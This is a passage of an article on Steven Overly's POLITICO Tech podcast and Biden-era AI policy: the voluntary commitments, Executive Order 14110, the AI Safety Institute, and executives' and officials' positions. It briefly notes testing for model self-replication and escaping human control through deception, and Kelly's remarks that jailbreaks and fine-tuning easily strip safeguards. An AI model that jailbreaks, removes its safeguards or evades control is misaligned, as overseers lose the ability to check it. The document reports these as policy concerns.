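# Steven Overly's POLITICO Tech podcast on the Biden administration's AI executive order and policy

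## The podcast, its host and the Biden AI measures

POLITICO Tech is a podcast about technology and politics that the American news organisation POLITICO launched in August 2023, with its reporter Steven Overly as host. The show's first year and a half overlapped with the Biden administration's attempt to govern artificial intelligence. The main parts of that attempt were the voluntary commitments (safety promises that leading AI companies made at the White House from July 2023), an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, and the US AI Safety Institute, a new government office for AI testing and guidance. Company executives, administration officials, lawmakers and reporters discussed these measures on the show.

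### Overly and the show

Overly started at The Washington Post, where he covered business and technology for seven years. *Overly to host "Politico Tech" podcast* (Roush, 2023) mentions his stories on the city's start-ups and on the rise and decline of one of them, LivingSocial. He joined POLITICO in May 2017. According to a staff memo reprinted in *Politico taps Overly as editorial director of Politico Live* (Roush, 2025), he covered Washington's investigations of the technology industry after the 2016 election, which concerned privacy, disinformation and market competition, and Silicon Valley's response to them. In early 2021 he moved to international trade. His years covering lobbying probably prepared him well for a programme on which many of the guests want something from Washington.

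According to the same memo, Overly helped create the podcast and hosted and produced all 381 episodes up to April 2025. He did not conduct every interview, however. His colleague Mohar Chatterjee, for instance, did the 11 August 2023 interview with Austin Carson, an organiser of a hacking event that the White House supported. Overly writes on his website that he worked with a senior producer and was responsible for "nearly every stage of episode development", including story angles, guest booking and scripts. The guests were therefore largely his choice, limited by who agreed to come, and are not a representative sample of opinion in Washington.

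The show began as a weekday programme. Episodes in its first six weeks ran from 12 to 22 minutes, according to POLITICO's listings. Most had a single guest, though on some days Overly talked with POLITICO reporters about the week ahead in Congress. In March 2025 POLITICO was still releasing several episodes a week, each 11 to 20 minutes long. By July it was releasing one a week, on Thursdays.

Overly has discussed his own work in at least one long interview, a conversation of about 41 minutes that Miriam Vogel, head of the organisation EqualAI, released on 1 October 2025 (Vogel, 2025, *AI Literacy Series Ep. 13*). EqualAI's summary lists the subjects as highlights of POLITICO's 2025 AI and technology summit, changes in the tech landscape since he first reported on it, AI in government and at work, and how to bring nuance and more people into conversations about AI. The summary does not quote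 him. It suggests an interest in nuance and in a wider range of voices, but has too little detail to support a claim about how he questions guests.

In April 2025 POLITICO made Overly editorial director of POLITICO Live, its events business. The memo said he would go on hosting "for the time being", and he did so through the autumn. The last episode in the weekly run that POLITICO listed, on President Trump's new Tech Force, came out on 18 December 2025 and was still the newest in June 2026. Roush (2026) reported in *Politico launches Decoded, a tech policy coverage initiative* that POLITICO launched Decoded, which draws on nearly 50 journalists, on 16 September 2026. Pod Engine's directory page *POLITICO Tech* now describes the same feed as "The Decoded Podcast", with episodes up to 19 October 2026. The page still lists Overly as host, though this may be left over from the old show. WNYC's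 *How Big Tech Lost the Midterms*, from November 2026, introduces the reporter Calder McHugh as Decoded's co-host, and it is unclear whether Overly has any part in Decoded.

### What survives of the episodes

The publicly available text of these interviews consists mostly of episode descriptions, summaries of two or three sentences that POLITICO published with each recording. A typical one accompanies the 22 August 2023 episode, in which Overly interviewed Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs. According to the description, Walker was one of the executives who signed "last month's White House AI safety pledge", wanted the pledge to become a global model, and explained why some of AI's legal risks remained unclear.

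The episode description is good evidence of when Walker appeared, for how long (17 minutes) and broadly which side he took. It doesn't show which of the promises he wanted other countries to copy, which legal risks he meant, or whether Overly pressed him on the absence of any penalty. Descriptions also serve to promote episodes, so the writer had reason to pick the sharpest line in the conversation and drop its qualifications. Even quotation marks can mislead a little. The description of a 3 August 2023 interview with Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, puts "doomsday scenarios" in quotation marks, and a reader cannot tell whether the phrase was Young's, Overly's or a stock phrase.

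Some episodes have fuller records. POLITICO's newsletter Digital Future Daily printed edited versions of certain interviews, with cuts but in the guests' own words. Pod Engine offers paying customers transcripts of 370 of the feed's 1,053 episodes but does not publish a breakdown by year. Most of the 1,053 episodes cannot be Overly's, because the feed goes back to March 2020 and includes older series, such as one on cybercrime from December 2022.

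### The voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023 the leaders of seven companies met Biden at the White House. The law firm Mintz's *The White House's Voluntary Framework for Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

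The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight promises. The first is the most detailed. Companies undertook to have people inside and outside the firm red-team their models, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. They were to pay particular attention to five things:

- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
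- help with cyberattacks
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- bias and other harms to society

Mintz summarises this promise as a test for "existential risk", a phrase that does not occur in the official text.

The companies also promised to work towards sharing information on risks with one another and with governments, to guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it), and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They would develop watermarks or other ways to show that a picture or recording came from AI, and publish reports on what each major new model could and could not safely do. The last two promises, to prioritise research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, are so general that it is hard to see how a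 company could break them.

Two clauses in the commitments matter for judging what executives later said. Where a promise mentions particular models, it covers only generative models more powerful overall than any released by July 2023 (the text names GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2), so those promises did not cover the products people were then using. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text sets no deadlines or penalties and creates no body to check compliance, so keeping the promises was up to the companies. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and in September described them as a bridge to government action while it drafted the order.

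### The executive order

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only where an existing law gives the president power over them. Executive Order 14110's main demand on AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct and question industry for national defence.

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. The order classed a foundation model as dual-use if it had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well, or could easily be modified to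 perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples of such tasks are making it easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model that met these criteria counted as dual-use even if it had safeguards.

Companies had to tell the government about current and planned training, who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of a computing cluster also had to report if it was in one data centre and could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At full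 theoretical speed, a cluster of exactly that size would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, though real training runs fall well short of full speed and would take longer.

A company over the threshold had to inform the government but did not need permission to train or release its model. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, issued guidance on red-teaming, a company had to hand over the results of any tests it had already done in four areas: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These closely match four of the five areas in the July commitments. The fifth, bias and societal harm, is missing from the reporting duty, although the order deals with discrimination at length elsewhere. The order therefore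 gave legal force to the part of the companies' promises closest to national security.

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog. The AP reported, in a story Fortune carried on the day Biden signed the order, that worries about false images and sounds led him to make labelling a priority. But section 4.5 of the order did not require companies to label AI content. It told the Commerce Department to report on the available methods, such as watermarking, within 240 days and then write guidance. It also told the White House budget office to issue guidance on how agencies should label the government's own content.

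Much of the rest of the safety section also assigns tasks to agencies. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines on red-teaming and secure development. Commerce was to consult the public on models whose weights anyone can download, and to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. The White House science office was to set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. An official told the AP that the deadlines ran from 90 to 365 days, with the safety and security items due first. The order stood for a little under fifteen months. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

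### The AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department announced in the week of the signing that it would set up the institute inside NIST. Its press release, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), describes an office that would support the department's new duties under the order, above all by evaluating the most advanced models. The institute would help develop standards for safety and testing, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could test models. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024, according to Husch Blackwell's *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).

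Kelly described the institute's powers most plainly at a public event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, not on the podcast. In the CSIS transcript, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she says "we're not a regulatory organization" and divides the institute's work into testing, guidance and research. When the event's host, Gregory Allen, suggested that she was not telling companies "thou shalt do this", she agreed that this was fair. The institute therefore needed a developer's consent to test a model before its release. It reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which, NIST announced, it planned to give them feedback on possible safety improvements. The institute could tell a company about a problem but had no authority to block the model's release.

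### Timeline

The daily show began on 2 August 2023, twelve days after the first seven companies made their commitments. The feed has no episodes between December 2022 and a trailer on 1 August, so the show did not cover those commitments as breaking news. Walker and other guests later discussed them. The show also did not cover every step of AI policy as it happened. On the day eight more companies signed up, the episode was about the Google antitrust trial.

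| Date | Policy event | POLITICO Tech |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make the voluntary commitments | Not yet running |
| 2 August 2023 | | First daily episode, with a departing White House official on microchips |
| 3 August 2023 | | Senator Todd Young on why he expects no sweeping AI law |
| 11 August 2023 | Hackers prepare to red-team AI systems with White House support | Austin Carson, one of the organisers |
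| 22 August 2023 | | Kent Walker of Google on the commitments |
| 6 September 2023 | | Mustafa Suleyman, head of Inflection, on ten steps to contain AI's dangers |
| 7 September 2023 | | Representative Ted Lieu on regulation by Congress |
| 12 September 2023 | Eight more companies join the commitments | The Google antitrust trial |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the executive order; Commerce announces the AI Safety Institute the same week | |
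| 7 February 2024 | Commerce introduces Kelly as the institute's director | |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | |
| 14 April 2025 | | Overly becomes editorial director of POLITICO Live and stays on as host |
| 18 December 2025 | | Last episode listed before the feed became Decoded |

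## Company executives on voluntary promises and regulation

Between August 2023 and November 2024, Overly interviewed executives from seven companies with a direct stake in AI rules. Most asked for some kind of rule, but they disagreed about which kind and tended to favour rules their own companies could easily accept.

### Google and the global pledge

Kent Walker wanted other countries to copy the voluntary commitments, which suited Google. The company sells its products in most of the world, so following one set of promises it had already made, with no penalties attached, would probably cost it less than complying with a different law in each country.

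Walker was more specific in The Hill's *Google global affairs chief says global alignment on AI ‘going surprisingly well’* (2023), where he argued against a single AI regulator and said "we need every agency to be an AI agency". He thought policy should fill gaps in existing law. Under that approach, a banking regulator would deal with AI in banks and an employment regulator with AI in hiring, but no regulator would have general authority over the models themselves.

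He has since moved some way from this, and Google now accepts a dedicated body for the most capable models. Frazier and Walker (2026) discussed its proposal for a "frontier AI regulatory organization" on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law. The industry would fund the organization and help to staff it, and a federal agency would oversee it, much as with FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. It would set standards for the most capable models and check that they met them, while existing law would cover everyday AI products. Walker called this light-touch regulation that would keep American models at the cutting edge.

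### Licences: Inflection and Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, which Google later bought, and by 2023 he was running the start-up Inflection. He had just published a book, *The Coming Wave*. In the 6 September episode, *This tech exec has a plan to rein in AI*, he argued for ten steps that governments and companies should take against AI's most destructive threats. The episode description doesn't list the steps.

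He was more specific in print interviews that week. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he cited air travel as a dangerous technology that "an extremely strict licensing regime" had made safe. Gordon (2023), in *U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’ to force adoption*, reported his idea for making AI companies accept rules. He reasoned that developers need Nvidia's chips to train large models, so a government that controls chip sales can make good behaviour a condition of buying them. Inflection had already made the White House promises, so a similar condition would have required little more of it. Chip makers had different interests. Intel's Bruce Andrews came on the show on 13 October to argue for looser limits on sales to China, where Intel had business to lose.

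Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, appeared on the podcast on 13 September, the day he joined other technology leaders at a Senate forum on AI. According to POLITICO's *What Microsoft's Brad Smith wants from Schumer on AI*, he set out the rules he wanted from Congress and explained why the rest of a "regulation-averse" industry should support them. The episode description doesn't name the rules, but Smith had testified to a Senate subcommittee the day before. He told senators that legislation had a critical role in overseeing AI (Smith, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, 2023). He also endorsed a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley as "a strong and positive step" (Microsoft, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, 2023).

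Microsoft had already proposed licences for advanced AI that May, along with a new agency and a "know your customer" rule like the one that makes banks check who their clients are. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) explained that the scheme depended on developers using the data centres of the big cloud companies, which include Microsoft. Microsoft would have had to follow the rules while also helping to apply them to its customers, some of whom compete with it in AI.

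Smith supported regulation but objected to some of what Washington did. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, quoted his complaint about "regulation without transparent or complete rules". The complaint fits what he wanted in 2023, because a company that plans to comply with licences needs to know the conditions. Smith returned to the POLITICO feed on 15 October 2026 for an episode titled "Microsoft's president warns the White House".

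### The open-model objection

An open model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, change and run it. Clem Delangue heads Hugging Face, a platform where developers share such models. In POLITICO's 21 September episode, *The Hugging Face case for open AI*, he defended open models as safe and as necessary to stop big technology companies from gaining more market power. He also said open-source AI had been vital to starting his company. Delangue (2023) had told a House committee in June that the company's mission was "to democratize good machine learning". Hugging Face needs developers to be free to publish, and it did not sign the White House commitments.

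Microsoft's know-your-customer proposal shows why he was worried. It assumes that a supplier can identify its customers and cut them off. Someone who publishes a model's weights can do neither, so they could not comply however careful they were. Fortune also pointed to a start-up, Together, that had proposed training large models on spare computing power, including people's laptops. Developers who trained that way would bypass the cloud companies. A licensing system might therefore burden open developers who want to obey the law and still miss those who don't, which is a problem for the safety case as well as for competition.

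Delangue's claim that open models are safe is harder to accept in full. TIME raised the worry that open models also reach people who would abuse them. In its profile, he answers that Hugging Face can enforce community standards to keep harmful models from spreading. That works for models the platform hosts, but does nothing about copies that people have already downloaded.

The disagreement wasn't simply between small companies and large ones. Salesforce, an investor in Hugging Face, had signed the voluntary commitments nine days before Delangue's episode. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, took a position close to his on 26 March 2024. According to POLITICO, she saw competition as key to minimising AI's risks and wanted regulators around the world to level the playing field. Competition can reduce dependence on a few suppliers, but it also increases the number of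 developers who might release something dangerous. POLITICO's description doesn't show how she weighed the two.

### Liability: IBM and Google

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wanted AI regulation to rely heavily on the courts. His interview of 10 October 2023 is better documented than most because POLITICO also published an article about it. POLITICO's *IBM CEO* reports that he wanted Washington to hold developers liable for flaws in their systems that cause real harm, and companies using those systems liable for misuse. For instance, an employer should not escape a discrimination charge because software made the decision. He opposed licences, which put him at odds with Microsoft, and he opposed the kind of broad legal immunity that social media companies have in the United States.

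Krishna thought companies would build safer systems if they could end up in court. He admitted that his view "doesn't probably make me very popular amongst everybody". IBM would face some risk too, but less than its rivals, because it mainly builds models for other businesses, which have their own reasons to obey the law. Members of the public use ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 directly, in ways their makers can't predict. IBM had also just promised to cover business customers accused of unintentionally breaching copyright with its AI, and Krishna expected this to "accelerate the market".

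He did not explain how lawmakers should enforce liability. Liability is also weaker than licensing in one respect, because courts usually act after the harm. That may be good enough for a biased hiring tool, but it is less reassuring when an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon, since the damage could be far larger than any company could pay for.

Krishna has kept most of these positions. The Daily Tribune (2025) reported that he was still arguing for liability and against licences. In May 2026, in Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he said that security reviews of AI must be finished within days or weeks. By then he objected to slow reviews and government overreach, but he called guardrails around innovation good.

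Google's answer on liability is much less clear. Tom Lue, general counsel of Google DeepMind, came on the show on 24 October 2023 to discuss how to assess AI's risks and who should bear responsibility for them. POLITICO's *Google DeepMind talks AI risks* (2023) records that he explained how the company was answering those questions, but not what the answers were. Lue had been a deputy general counsel under President Obama, according to Robertson's *5 questions for Google DeepMind's Tom Lue* (2023).

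Google's general counsel, Halimah DeLaine Prado, appeared on the show on 13 November. That day Google sued unidentified scammers who were using a fake version of its chatbot to spread malware. POLITICO presented the lawsuit as Google's example of how it protects consumers, and called the liability Google would assume "another matter". Three Google executives had now discussed legal risk on the show in under three months, and none of the episode descriptions records how much of that risk Google was willing to bear. The executives may have been more forthcoming in the interviews. But Google offers a chatbot to the public, so it had more to lose than IBM from a clear answer.

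### Safety testing and the advantage of size

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, appeared on the podcast around the first week of May 2024. He said that building a safe model, Claude, would set the company apart from competitors. He was in Washington to push for safety testing and product standards. POLITICO ended its summary of his case by asking, "Will that ultimately help established companies like his?"

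Regulation could benefit Anthropic. Much of the cost of testing a model is the same whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a large company can bear it more easily. Anthropic was also already spending money on safety, and a legal requirement would make its competitors do the same. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, later made the charge much more harshly. Albergotti (2025) reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Sacks accused Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had faced the same suspicion in 2023 and said that his company did not want regulatory capture.

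A commercial motive does not show that the tests are useless, though. Whether they shut out small companies depends mostly on who has to take them. For most models, the executive order required reporting only for training on a scale that an ordinary start-up could not afford. That threshold largely resolves the complaint about size, but not Delangue's, because a developer who publishes the weights of a very large model still can't control what users do with it.

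In 2026, Walker objected to thresholds based on the amount of computing used to train a model, because smaller models are becoming more capable. He preferred to sort models by what they can do. That would cover small but dangerous models, but it would also bring more small developers into the system, reviving a complaint that the computing threshold had mostly resolved. Frazier asked him whether Google's proposed organisation was another attempt by big technology companies to build a "regulatory moat". Walker replied that its designers should learn from similar earlier bodies about boards and incentives, and that standards would fall behind the technology without experts from the cutting edge. This is a fair argument for including the companies' expertise, but it doesn't explain why their smaller competitors should trust the result.

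### OpenAI and competition with China

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, appeared on the podcast on 22 November 2024, less than three weeks after Trump won the presidential election. He proposed government investment in data, energy and chips to keep the United States competitive with China, according to POLITICO's *What OpenAI wants from Trump* (2024). OpenAI needs large amounts of all three to train and run its models. The episode description focuses on building faster and doesn't mention testing or any other safety measure, though Lehane may have discussed them in the episode.

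In *5 questions for Jack Clark* (2025), an interview from the following March, Clark instead used concern about China to argue for more government testing. He said the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that notable models would not come only from America, and that the government needed to be able to test foreign and domestic systems for national security risks. He also wanted better protection against states that might steal American companies' technology. Both companies had found an argument likely to appeal to the new administration, and Anthropic used it to keep asking for much of what it had wanted under Biden.

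### Whether the companies kept their promises

The most thorough outside check of the voluntary commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scores sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024, on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight promises. For the red-teaming promise, three indicators measure whether a company tests its models itself, whether it brings in outsiders, and whether the tests cover all the risks that the commitments list.

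Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 decisions in all. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point where the documents showed that a company had done what the indicator required. They agreed 75.6% of the time and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises.

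The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against about 45% for those that signed that September. The six signatories whose executives appear above scored as follows:

| Company | Guest | All indicators | Red-teaming | Security of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lehane | 83% | 100% | 67% |
| Anthropic | Clark | 80% | 100% | 67% |
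| Google | Walker, Lue, DeLaine Prado | 77% | 67% | 33% |
| Microsoft | Smith | 73% | 33% | 67% |
| IBM | Krishna | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Inflection | Suleyman | 37% | 0% | 0% |

Companies whose executives called for strict rules did not reliably score higher. Microsoft had published evidence of internal red-teaming, but not of outside testing or of tests across all the listed risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for testing across all the risks, and only they earned the point for sharing information with the government, which they got for their agreements with the AI Safety Institute. Inflection's low score reflects less on Suleyman, who had left in March 2024 to run Microsoft's consumer AI business.

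The companies averaged 92% on watermarking, but half of them made no audio or image models and so met most of that promise by default. Wang and colleagues give the average for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 23% in another, both poor results. The figures differ because the lower one counts Palantir as zero and the higher one counts it as fully compliant.

A company that scored zero on a promise may still have kept it. Except for the promise to publish reports on their models, the companies never promised to disclose their compliance, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret. The red-teaming promise covered only models stronger than those already released, so Inflection could have skipped the tests on a weaker model without breaking that promise. A point can also overstate what a company has done. Meta got one for protecting children because it works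 with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Published documents also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The early signatories may have scored well because they already worked this way, the explanation Wang and colleagues favour. The journalist Melissa Heikkilä questioned the first seven signatories for MIT Technology Review in 2024, and all but Inflection replied, but their answers did not settle the matter. Wang and colleagues report that she found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information.

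Trump's repeal of the executive order left the commitments in place, but the scores stop at the end of 2024 and don't cover the much stronger models released since. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies making such promises should report publicly after six months on what they have done about each one. They single out Anthropic for a web page that pairs its commitments with its actions, but note that the page doesn't establish whether the company has met them.

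## Administration officials on the order and the AI Safety Institute

Most of the officials Overly interviewed about AI had helped write the Biden measures or had to carry them out, so their interviews are good evidence of how the administration wanted people to understand its policy, but weaker evidence of whether it worked.

### Explaining the order

Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, appeared on the podcast on 29 September 2023, a month before Biden signed the order. Bloomberg Law's *AI Rules Can Draw on Approach to Cyber, White House Adviser Says* (2024) reported that she helped write it. POLITICO described the order she was discussing as a way "to capture the good and minimize the bad from AI". The benefits of AI were therefore part of the official case from the start, though officials talked about them more the following spring.

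Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, appeared on the podcast the day after the signing. POLITICO Tech's *The TL;DR on Biden’s AI EO* (2023) presents the order as a message to Washington, Silicon Valley and the world that the United States would create AI and regulate it. The episode lasted only about eleven minutes, though the order is long.

Buchanan explained it more fully on another podcast, in the Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (19 June 2024). He told the host, Tammy Haddad, that the order "doesn't limit what they [companies] can develop" but makes sure they are doing their safety tests. That sounds stricter than the order was, since the order set no level of safety that a model had to reach.

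Haddad also asked who checked the voluntary commitments. Buchanan said the companies had made them to the public as well as to the president, so anyone could read the safety reports and hold the companies to account. She objected that people don't even read their privacy settings. He agreed, but said the reports on Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude had attracted much more attention than privacy settings do. He has a point, since a few researchers can read such reports for everyone else. But they can read only what a company chooses to publish, and Buchanan acknowledged that the government could not make companies tell the public more.

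He seems to have worried mainly about people misusing AI. Dmitri Alperovitch interviewed him at the White House for Geopolitics Decanted's *All Things AI*. According to the summary, "Terminator AIs" are not coming to kill us, but "evil people using AI" might. That wording may be the podcast's rather than his, but the AI Safety Institute's first guidelines on advanced models also focused on misuse.

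### China, patents and Wall Street

Buchanan returned to the podcast on 4 March 2024, a week after the administration took two actions to limit China's access to data on Americans. According to POLITICO, he explained why the actions were necessary and how they fitted into the president's AI agenda. In October 2023, Thea Rozman Kendler of the Commerce Department had discussed tighter controls on selling China the chips used to develop advanced AI. The government had the power to ban those sales but not the release of a new American model.

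Kathi Vidal, director of the US Patent and Trademark Office, appeared on 12 February 2024, the day her office published guidelines on inventions made with AI. Under the guidelines, an AI system cannot be an inventor, but a person who uses one can. POLITICO's description doesn't mention the executive order, but section 5.2 of the order gave the patent office 120 days to publish guidance on AI and inventorship. Vidal's office published it about two weeks early. In July, the office issued further guidance on which inventions can qualify for a patent, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*.

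Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, warned on 19 March that Wall Street's rush to adopt AI could create new weaknesses in the financial system. He wanted regulators to work together in a new way. His warning points to a difficulty with the agency-by-agency approach that Google's Kent Walker favoured, because no single regulator is responsible for a weakness that spreads across banks, brokers and insurers.

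### The agreement with Britain

Britain was also competing for influence over AI policy. Its technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, appeared on the show three times in under six months. She first appeared on 17 October 2023, two weeks before Britain's AI safety summit. Two days later, Overly's guest was Emran Mian, a senior British technology official, whom he had interviewed live at a gathering in the British ambassador's residence. Donelan returned in November. In POLITICO Tech's *Inside Michelle Donelan’s British tech invasion* (2023), she explained how Britain and the United States would work together on AI's risks and offered advice to American policymakers.

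Her third visit, on 2 April 2024, followed the signing of a memorandum of understanding on AI safety research and testing. The description of POLITICO Tech's *What a U.S.-UK AI alliance really means* (2024) includes the question of what the agreement would mean in practice, but not her answer.

Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's director, gave a partial answer at the CSIS event on 31 July. She said the agreement was going well "so far" and that her staff had been able to use sets of tests the British institute had already built. Britain published much of this work through a platform called Inspect. Gregory Allen, the host, said the British institute had a budget of £50 million a year and had already hired dozens of technical staff, so the newer American office had a good deal to gain. Kelly's examples were of shared tools, and she mentioned joint tests only as a possibility for the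 wider network of national institutes that governments had agreed in Seoul that May to form.

Allen suggested that companies would also save a lot of work if Europe and the United States measured safety in the same way, even if Europe required a model to score ten and the United States only five. Kelly agreed that this was one of the aims. It was a realistic goal for an institute that could not regulate, because countries can use the same measurements without passing the same laws.

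### The turn towards benefits

Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, appeared on the show on 14 May 2024. Biden liked to talk about AI's "promise and peril", and according to POLITICO Tech's *What Biden's 'next chapter' of AI looks like* (2024), much of his agenda had so far dealt with the peril. The White House was now turning to "aspirational" uses of AI, though the remaining dangers could complicate this change of tone.

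Prabhakar described the change herself four days earlier, in Robertson's *5 questions for Arati Prabhakar* (2024). She said the administration had started by managing the risks through the voluntary commitments, talks with Congress and the executive order. Now, she said, it was time to "go big with AI" and use it to improve health, schools and weather forecasts and cut carbon emissions.

Prabhakar held a conference on such uses on 13 June. In an interview the day before, Hendrix's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2024), she said she wanted to pursue the opportunities as aggressively as the risks. She said the government should be involved because many public uses need models trained on specialised data, such as readings from weather sensors or clinical records, and the market won't necessarily build those models. That work needs money, and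 she complained that Congress had just made a significant cut to federal research spending.

She told Hendrix that people had spent a year wondering which harm from generative AI would first appear on a massive scale, and she thought it was fake nude images, especially of women and girls. The White House asked companies to act, including payment processors, some of which had terms against such transactions but did not enforce them. Eleven months after the voluntary commitments, the administration's quickest response to a new harm was again to ask companies for help while it pressed Congress to legislate.

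The emphasis shifted between 2023 and 2024, though perhaps by less than the episode descriptions suggest. Neuberger worked on national security and Prabhakar on science, so they would probably have stressed different things in any year.

### Kelly's case for safety

Kelly appeared on the podcast on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the signing, when several of the order's deadlines fell due. POLITICO Tech's *It's a big deadline day for Biden's AI executive order* lists the institute's new guidelines and its future as her subjects. POLITICO's newsletter also published Overly's edited interview with her that day, *5 questions for the AI Safety Institute's Elizabeth Kelly* (2024).

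She rejected the idea that safety holds back innovation. She argued that safety makes people trust AI, trust makes them use it, and wider use leads to more innovation. Without safety, she said, AI "can't go from a novelty to a driver of the economy". She made the same argument at CSIS five days later, and in October she gave a talk at Stanford titled *How AI Safety Enables Innovation* (Stanford Cyber Policy Center, 2024).

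The argument depends on customers being able to judge safety. Allen compared AI to an electric car with a 10% chance of bursting into flames, which few people would buy. Drivers would soon hear about the fires, but someone using a chatbot can't see how easily a stranger could get it to help with a cyberattack. If customers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, a company that pays for better testing may win no more trust than a competitor with better advertising.

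Kelly gave a partial answer when she told CSIS that the new guidelines would help buyers know what to ask developers. She agreed with Allen's example of a bank's technology chief who demands proof before letting customers use a model. That could work for a bank, which has experts and can choose another developer, but it does much less for a person choosing an app.

People had also not waited for AI to be safe before using it. Kelly told Overly that existing safeguards were inadequate, yet a month earlier Buchanan had said that Apple's plans showed AI "going mainstream". A more modest version of her argument still holds. She said at CSIS that if something went wrong, it could be one of the biggest obstacles to innovation, and a bad accident could turn people against AI even if they had trusted it before. But the accident would hurt every company, including those that had been careful, so each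 has some reason to leave prevention to the others. This is a good argument for government involvement, and a stronger one than the need for consumer trust.

The larger gap in Kelly's argument concerns people who are not customers. A man who wants to make a fake nude image of a classmate may prefer the tool with the weakest safeguards, and she has no say in which one he picks. Victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon have no say either. Kelly mentioned several of these harms to Overly, but her argument gives companies little commercial reason to prevent them. Legal liability, which IBM's Arvind Krishna wanted, would give them more reason to do so.

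At CSIS she cited aircraft safety as a field where American leadership had helped innovation, but acknowledged that aviation has requirements while her institute offered only guidance. The example supports her case less well than that of Mustafa Suleyman, who had used air travel to argue for strict licensing.

### Weak safeguards and the call on Congress

When Overly asked which technology was overhyped, Kelly chose many of the tools meant to make AI safe. Kelly said it was too easy to jailbreak a model, or get it to break its own rules. People could also remove a model's safety measures by fine-tuning it (training it a little further), and they could easily remove watermarks. Companies later scored very well on their voluntary commitment to watermarking, but a company could keep that commitment and still leave people unable to recognise a fake.

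Kelly said the administration had used "every lever at our disposal" and that Congress now had to act. She asked for a comprehensive privacy law and for spending on talent, research and safety. In the printed interview, she did not ask for the power to require tests or stop a release. Buchanan had been more direct, telling Haddad that the government had no authority to demand more secure AI systems and that what it could make companies disclose was "ultimately a congressional question".

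The institute also needed help from Congress. Prabhakar told Hendrix that it had an initial budget but would need much more. In August, in another Washington AI Network interview, *Exclusive Interview* (2024), Kelly pointed to progress in the Senate on the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have formally authorised the institute. Without such a law, its future depended largely on who was president.

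### What the draft guidelines asked of developers

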